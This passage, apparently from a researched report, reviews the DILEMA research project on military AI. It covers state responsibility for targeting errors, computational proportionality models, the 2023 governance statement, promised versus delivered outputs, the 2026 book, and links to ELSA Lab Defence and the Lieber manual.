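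Interviews are good evidence of how practitioners work with these systems and what worries them, but weaker evidence of how accurate the systems are. Klonowska's thesis is also under embargo until March 2028, so outsiders can't yet judge her choice of interviewees or how far the findings apply beyond the forces she studied.

In a chapter for the project's 2026 book, Klonowska and Woodcock also argue against the habit of asking whether humans or AI perform better in war. According to the Asser Institute's *[New publication] Rhetoric and regulation* (2025), they say this comparison overlooks how people and software change each other's work. For instance, a program may be better than an analyst at finding vehicles in photographs but still make the headquarters worse at avoiding harm to civilians if it produces more targets than the staff can check. Comparisons of speed and accuracy are still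 useful for choosing between two systems, but they can't establish whether an armed force using either of them will comply with the law.

### Who answers for a mistake

Boutin's 2022 article examined state responsibility, a subject scholars had relatively neglected. Its argument that a state can breach its duties while developing or buying a system is more important given Woodcock's 50 errors. Every officer who approved one of those targets may have acted reasonably, but the ministry knew, or could have found out, that about one recommendation in 20 would be wrong. Boutin's approach focuses on what the ministry did about that error rate. Klonowska's work complicates this because development continues after the purchase. If engineers retrain the system in the field, the duty to build in compliance presumably applies to every update.

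Pacholska was more confident that existing law can cope. Her project's report on CORDIS concludes that military AI raises no intrinsically unique legal problems and that there is no "accountability gap" once a harmful outcome counts as a violation. Commanders and their states are already responsible for targeting decisions, with or without AI. She suggested treating future weapons that could change their own operating rules as agents of the state, much like state organs, according to the Asser Institute's *[New publication] Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction*.

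The condition "once it counts as a violation" is important because, on Pacholska's interpretation, a mistaken attack on civilians is wrongful only if the state can't show that a reasonable commander, with the information available, would have taken the target for a military objective. Woodcock expects machine learning to loosen this standard. If a reasonable commander is one who trusts a system with good test results, many mistakes will never count as violations, and the question of who is responsible for them won't arise. Pacholska sees the same difficulty, and identified the unclear legal status of such mistakes as the main unsolved problem.

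They differ more about the technology. Pacholska's report lists as a main finding that AI-enabled weapons often comply better with humanitarian law than the systems they replaced. She isn't comparing them with people, but this is still close to the sort of general claim Klonowska and Woodcock distrust. The report also lists the finding that human control over every step of an attack is "either legally required to ensure accountability or ethically superior". That fits so badly with her other conclusions that the sentence may be missing a negative.

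### Rules in code and rules in use

The sharpest disagreement in the project is between the work on computer models and the two theses, and it does not divide the researchers by discipline. Woodcock and Pacholska wrote *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (2022) with Zurek and van Engers. It presents a model for weighing incidental harm against military advantage in decision-support systems. Less than two years later, Woodcock concluded in an article of her own that such systems cannot currently make the contextual, qualitative and value-based judgements that proportionality requires, according to the Asser Institute's *[New publication] The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments* (2023).

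These positions are partly compatible, since trying to build a model is a good way to find out where it fails. Zurek and colleagues also considered the scores for harm and advantage the main difficulty. But they saw explicit tests as a way to make legal reasoning transparent, while Woodcock worries that the same tests would change the reasoning. A commander who sees a ratio of 0.29 and a limit of 0.3 may ask whether the ratio is correct instead of whether the deaths are excessive.

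Klonowska's findings raise a different problem for the model. Its legal tests are fixed and people can inspect them, but the scores that go into the tests come from parts that engineers may retrain. Suppose an update raises the expected harm of the night strike from 2 to 4. The ratio rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and the program now classifies the attack as unlawful instead of lawful, though neither the circumstances nor the legal test has changed. If the new estimate is more accurate, the update has prevented an unlawful attack. But an update that wrongly lowered the estimate could permit one, and a lawyer who checked only the rules would not find the error.

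## The timetable, and what was delivered against the plan

DILEMA formally began in September 2020. According to the Asser Institute's *About the Project*, it would run for four years, which means until the end of August 2024. The institute's general list of projects, however, gives the end date as 31 December 2024, without explaining the extra four months.

The later date is probably right, because the Asser Institute scheduled two DILEMA workshops for October and November 2024. The computer science post was due to start a year after the project did, and the pandemic disrupted much research that began in 2020, so an extension would not have been unusual. Somebody may also have just entered the last day of the calendar year.

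A grant pays mainly for researchers' time over a fixed period, and what they write often comes out much later. Klonowska and Woodcock defended their theses in March 2026, and the project's book followed in April, 15 months after even the later end date. Some of the research also took place after the funded period. Woodcock's doctorate ran from 2020 to 2025, according to the biographical note in *Human-machine (learning) interactions*. She credits the NWO programme but does not say in her funding note who paid her salary in 2025.

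| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| September 2020 | Formal start |
| 29 June 2022 | Symposium on interim results |
| 8 February 2023 | Policy statement |
| 21 March 2023 | Public consultation on values opens |
| 12–13 October 2023 | Conference in The Hague |
| 15 October 2024 | Workshop on simulations |
| 6–7 November 2024 | Workshop on rules of engagement |
| 31 December 2024 | End date in the institute's project list |
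| 18 and 25 March 2026 | Klonowska and Woodcock defend their theses |
| 7 April 2026 | Open-access book |

At the 2022 symposium, five team members presented unfinished work to the project's partners and other stakeholders, according to the Asser Institute's *2022 Research Highlights and Overview* (2023). Boutin, for example, spoke about states' obligations before they deploy a system, and Zurek about making an autonomous device follow humanitarian law. Organisations such as Thales and the Ministry of Defence could respond while the researchers still had time to revise their work. The overview lists the talks but not the partners' reactions.

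### What the institute had promised

The Asser Institute described the planned scholarly work in *Research Project* and the practical results in *Societal Relevance and Impact*. The programme was ambitious for a project with three research posts.

The table below compares these promises with what the institute and its researchers have made public. Work marked "No public trace" may still have taken place, because armed forces often keep their rules of engagement secret and an institute has little reason to advertise a closed course for officers.

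| Promised | Public evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Hague Consensus" on public values, with expert meetings twice a year | Separate workshops, but no agreed text or regular series | No public trace |
| Public survey on values | Consultation in 2023 | Delivered |
| About two interdisciplinary papers a year | Three in 2022 | Delivered, at least in that year |
| Policy guidelines on human control | Statement with ten recommendations | Delivered in another form |
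| Technical standards for testing and certification | Computer models and book chapters | Delivered in another form |
| Testing lab in The Hague | None | No public trace |
| Model rules of engagement | Workshop and policy brief | Delivered in another form |
| Training for armed forces | General courses on AI and law | Delivered in another form |
| Public outreach, including a hackathon | Nine lectures and other events, but no sign of the hackathon | Mostly delivered |

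Each paper was supposed to have at least two authors from different disciplines. Lawyers and computer scientists co-wrote three of the nine publications on the institute's list for 2022, if Kwik counts as a member of the consortium. These papers came out as working papers and conference papers rather than in the dedicated series the institute had planned.

No philosopher co-wrote any of the nine publications with a lawyer or a computer scientist, although Soltanzadeh and Klonowska gave three joint talks on agency that year. The project needed this kind of collaboration most, because the other two posts were meant to build on the philosopher's work.

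### The statement and the consultation

In January 2023 Boutin and five colleagues (Klonowska, Pacholska, Soltanzadeh, Woodcock and Zurek) completed the *DILEMA Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military*. The Asser Institute published it on 8 February, a week before governments met in The Hague for the first REAIM summit on responsible military AI.

The team's first recommendation was that international rules should cover much more than autonomous weapons, and in particular the decision-support systems that armed forces use for intelligence and finding targets. Governments should also consider how AI systems affect one another. Suppose one program picks out vehicles in drone footage and another ranks them by threat. The ranking program may work perfectly and still put a school bus near the top, because the first program labelled it a troop carrier.

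Diplomats had mostly discussed autonomous weapons in terms of "meaningful human control". The team thought this phrase had been helpful at first but missed how people and software influence each other. It preferred human agency, which it related to deliberation, perception, setting goals and making decisions. Human agency better describes what can go wrong in a headquarters, but it is harder to regulate. An inspector can check whether an operator is able to stop a weapon, but it is much less clear how to check whether software has narrowed an officer's view of the situation.

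The team warned that using data-driven algorithms to identify people as targets poses serious risks of breaking the law. It asked for precise criteria that humans define and that match international law, but not for a ban. Opponents of all algorithmic targeting of people would probably find this too weak, since a precise criterion such as "carries a rifle" also fits a farmer guarding livestock.

Much of the statement concerns the time before a system reaches the battlefield. The team recommended that companies involve legal advisers, ethicists and the eventual users in design, and that states ensure private developers under their jurisdiction respect humanitarian and human rights law. It also recommended that AI used in targeting "should become subject to" legal review under Article 36, with repeated checks once a system is in use. The wording suggests that the team was proposing a change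 and did not think all states already reviewed such software.

The statement is less useful on where people must stay in charge. The team said that armed forces should not delegate decisions that necessarily require human judgement, but it didn't say which decisions those are, so the advice is close to a tautology. The promised guidelines were meant to settle this in detail for design, acquisition and deployment. After UN talks on military AI in June 2026, the Asser Institute (2026) reported that Bo and Woodcock still listed "concrete, context-dependent measures to preserve human agency" among the things that states and experts need to identify.

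The institute opened its public consultation six weeks after it published the statement, so the answers can't have influenced the ten recommendations. The Asser Institute's *Public Consultation on Principles and Values for Military AI* (2023) invited experts and the general public to fill in a short, anonymous online survey about how they saw military AI and what principles and values should guide its development and use. The number of respondents and the results don't appear to be public, and no later item in the project's news list announces them.

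An open survey like this can reveal values the researchers hadn't thought of. It is a poor way to measure how common those values are, because people decide whether to take part, and a campaign group or an officers' association could send the link to all its members. Even a large number of responses would not have solved that problem.

The team seems to have been aware of such difficulties. On 26 April 2023 it held a workshop with the University of New South Wales in Canberra, which had its own project on military AI. The Asser Institute's *Critical Reflections on AI Ethics Principles and Societal Inputs* (2023) noted that lists of ethical principles have an unclear role and are not legally binding. Participants were to discuss what such lists add to existing law and how far the public should help write them. Boutin spoke about the first question from the perspective of international law,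 while Christine Boshuijzen-van Burken, from Canberra, and Shannon Spruit, a co-founder of the consultation firm Populytics, spoke about collecting the public's values for use in design.

This was a useful discussion, but the Hague Consensus was supposed to go further. Its experts were to meet twice a year and agree on which values matter and how to interpret and rank them. The project's news list includes three expert meetings, but two seem to predate the grant, and the third dealt with the narrower subject of distinction under humanitarian law. The experts may also have met privately.

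Zurek and colleagues had no agreed list of values to turn into goal functions, so they worked from the rules of humanitarian law. This made the work possible, but it left out the step in which people from outside the legal field could have disagreed.

### Standards, a testing lab and rules of engagement

The institute promised standards that industry and governments could use directly to test and certify a system. Most of the published work is at an earlier stage. Zurek and colleagues showed how a program might apply the legal tests, and several researchers have argued for particular kinds of review, but a certifier would still have to decide what counts as a pass.

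A testing lab in The Hague would have put the standards into practice, starting with military AI and possibly extending later to other uses and other parts of international law. None of the about 65 entries in the project's news list mentions the lab. Such a lab would need engineers, equipment and access to systems whose details armed forces and manufacturers tend to keep secret. The grant probably could not have covered all that along with several years of salaries, so the institute would have needed a partner to provide much of it.

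The nearest public activity may be the workshop of 15 October 2024 at the University of Amsterdam, on agent-based simulations of "disruptive autonomous devices". In an agent-based simulation, researchers program many separate actors with their own rules and watch what happens when they interact. For instance, they could simulate drones that obey a rule against firing near civilians and see whether the rule still works when the drones lose contact with one another. Researchers can test ideas cheaply this way, but they can't use a simulation to certify a real system, which may behave differently from the simulated one.

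Rules of engagement are instructions to armed forces on when and how they may use force. They can be stricter than the law, so a state could use them to limit AI without waiting for a treaty. The institute planned to examine existing rules with the Ministry of Defence and NATO, then draft model rules with thresholds for human control. In an invented example, such a rule might bar officers from approving a person as a target based on a classifier alone.

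The subject came up at the project's 2023 conference, where Marcin Marcinko of the Jagiellonian University in Kraków asked whether autonomous weapons need their own rules. DILEMA returned to it in November 2024 in a two-day workshop with ELSA Lab Defence, a Dutch consortium on the ethical, legal and societal aspects of military AI. The Asser Institute's *Can Rules of Engagement and military directives effectively control military AI?*, which presumably reports on the same workshop, describes seminars and a detailed use case. The participants concluded that rules must fit the context, and that governing AI well requires thorough risk assessments, clear instructions and continuing training for operators. This is sensible advice for someone drafting rules, but it does not include model rules that a ministry could adopt.

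Training is harder to judge. The institute had planned courses for soldiers and policymakers with partners such as the Netherlands Defence Academy, using simulations and serious games. The training it ran publicly was a winter academy on AI and international law. In the five-day course of February 2022, Zurek demonstrated the technology, Soltanzadeh introduced the philosophy of technology, and Pacholska and Klonowska taught a workshop on humanitarian law. These subjects closely match the planned curriculum, but the course was general. In 2026 the institute also mentioned customised training when describing its dialogue with ministries and industry, but did not link this training to DILEMA.

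### The 2026 book

Boutin, Woodcock and Soltanzadeh edited the project's largest joint publication, the open-access book *Legal, Ethical, and Technical Dilemmas in Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its 13 chapters are in four parts. The first part opens with a chapter that presents DILEMA as an attempt to bridge disciplines, then covers normative reasoning and Klonowska and Woodcock's criticism of comparisons between humans and AI. The second part covers legal and ethical challenges, the third technical approaches, and the fourth governance and accountability.

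The book's editors argue that military AI changes what agency, responsibility and control involve. They call for new forms of governance, technical design that takes account of ethics, and stronger ways to ensure legal compliance. They also want clearly stated limits on the use of AI.

Much of the book goes back to the conference of October 2023. The Asser Institute's *DILEMA 2023 Conference* (2023) lists 19 papers in six panels, and six of the book's chapters have the same titles as papers on that list or very similar ones. Noam Lubell, a law professor at the University of Essex, gave a keynote lecture on whether the law requires human judgement at all. The project had set out to test the assumption that it does.

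One of the six is Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan's chapter on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. In the 2023 conference paper, Hoffberger-Pippan argued that such models most likely count as decision-support systems in military use, and that states arguably have to review them under Article 36. Students at a US Marine Corps school used Hermes, an experimental model built by the company Scale AI, in a planning exercise. A lot depends on what a model is used for, because helping students plan has at most an indirect connection to an attack, while recommending targets has a direct one. The same model could do both, so a legal review would have to consider its uses as well as its code.

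Another chapter that began at the conference is about working out a system's requirements from the setting in which people will use it. Iris Cohen and Gregor Pavlin of Thales Nederland presented the original paper, on methods for verification and certification. Thales therefore contributed some research of its own to DILEMA, published under its engineers' names so readers can take the source into account.

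Bächle (2026), in *The AI-Augmented Super Soldier*, is more sceptical of the project's vocabulary. He argues that responsibility, control and accountability offer a reassuring basis for discussing military AI but often fit badly with how people and machines interact. His example is a soldier whose abilities are enhanced by technology. If a headset highlights a figure in red before the soldier has consciously noticed anyone, for instance, it is difficult to say where the machine's contribution ends and the soldier's judgement begins. This is a problem for any design standard that assigns each task to either the soldier or the machine.

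The chapter closest to the promised testing standards is *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (2026). It deals with civilian harm that nobody could have predicted, even after a careful legal review, and that lawyers often treat as an accident the law has to tolerate. It argues that armed forces should report and analyse each failure, then use the results when they review the system again and decide how to deploy it. This could make a repetition much less likely, even if the first accident may be unavoidable.

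Suppose a system mistakes a water tanker for a fuel truck because of an unusual shadow. After the first strike, the armed force knows about the error and can restrict the system's use at that time of day. A commander who ignores that error would find it much harder to call a second strike a reasonable mistake. This partly answers Woodcock's worry about systematic harm.

It works only if somebody finds out that the truck was carrying water, which may take an investigation on enemy territory, and if the armed force is willing to record the mistake. Klonowska's work on tinkering is another reason for caution, since a formal process of learning from accidents could make a system's present faults easier to tolerate. It would help to decide in advance how many failures are acceptable before the system is taken out of service.

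### ELSA Lab Defence and the manual on AI in warfare

Some of the practical work that DILEMA promised is now taking place in ELSA Lab Defence, which received its funding in 2022. The two projects held a joint workshop on rules of engagement and share two researchers, Kwik and Bo. Bo also helped organise DILEMA's 2023 conference.

Kwik and Bo have developed a framework and toolkit for assessing whether a military AI system is legally acceptable. The Asser Institute attributes the toolkit, which was still forthcoming in July 2026, to ELSA Lab Defence. It describes DILEMA separately as fundamental research that led to publications such as the book. It would therefore be wrong to count the toolkit as one of DILEMA's results, although it sounds much like the compliance tools in the project's plan and DILEMA may have influenced it through the people involved.

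DILEMA is less closely connected to a new manual on the law of AI in warfare. The manual is a project of the Lieber Institute at West Point, where Klonowska did part of her thesis research, and she is now its managing director. Michael Schmitt and Sean Watts lead the project, which aims to give commanders and legal advisers a practical guide to how existing law applies. According to the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, drafting began on 15 January 2025, two weeks after DILEMA's listed end.

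Kwik is on the drafting team, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Jonathan Kwik*. The Netherlands Defence Academy, where Zwanenburg is a professor, is a partner and helped run a workshop on AI in cyber operations in October 2025. These links are through people and their employers, and the Lieber Institute does not describe the manual as a continuation of DILEMA. The manual's scope is also much wider, with workshops on naval warfare, multinational operations and chemical, biological and nuclear materials.

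The Lieber Institute expects work on the manual to continue into 2027, while *AI Law and Governance*, from the Centre for International Law in Singapore, gives 2028 as the expected year of publication. Klonowska's thesis suggests that the manual will be hard to keep current, since armed forces may change their software several times before publication.
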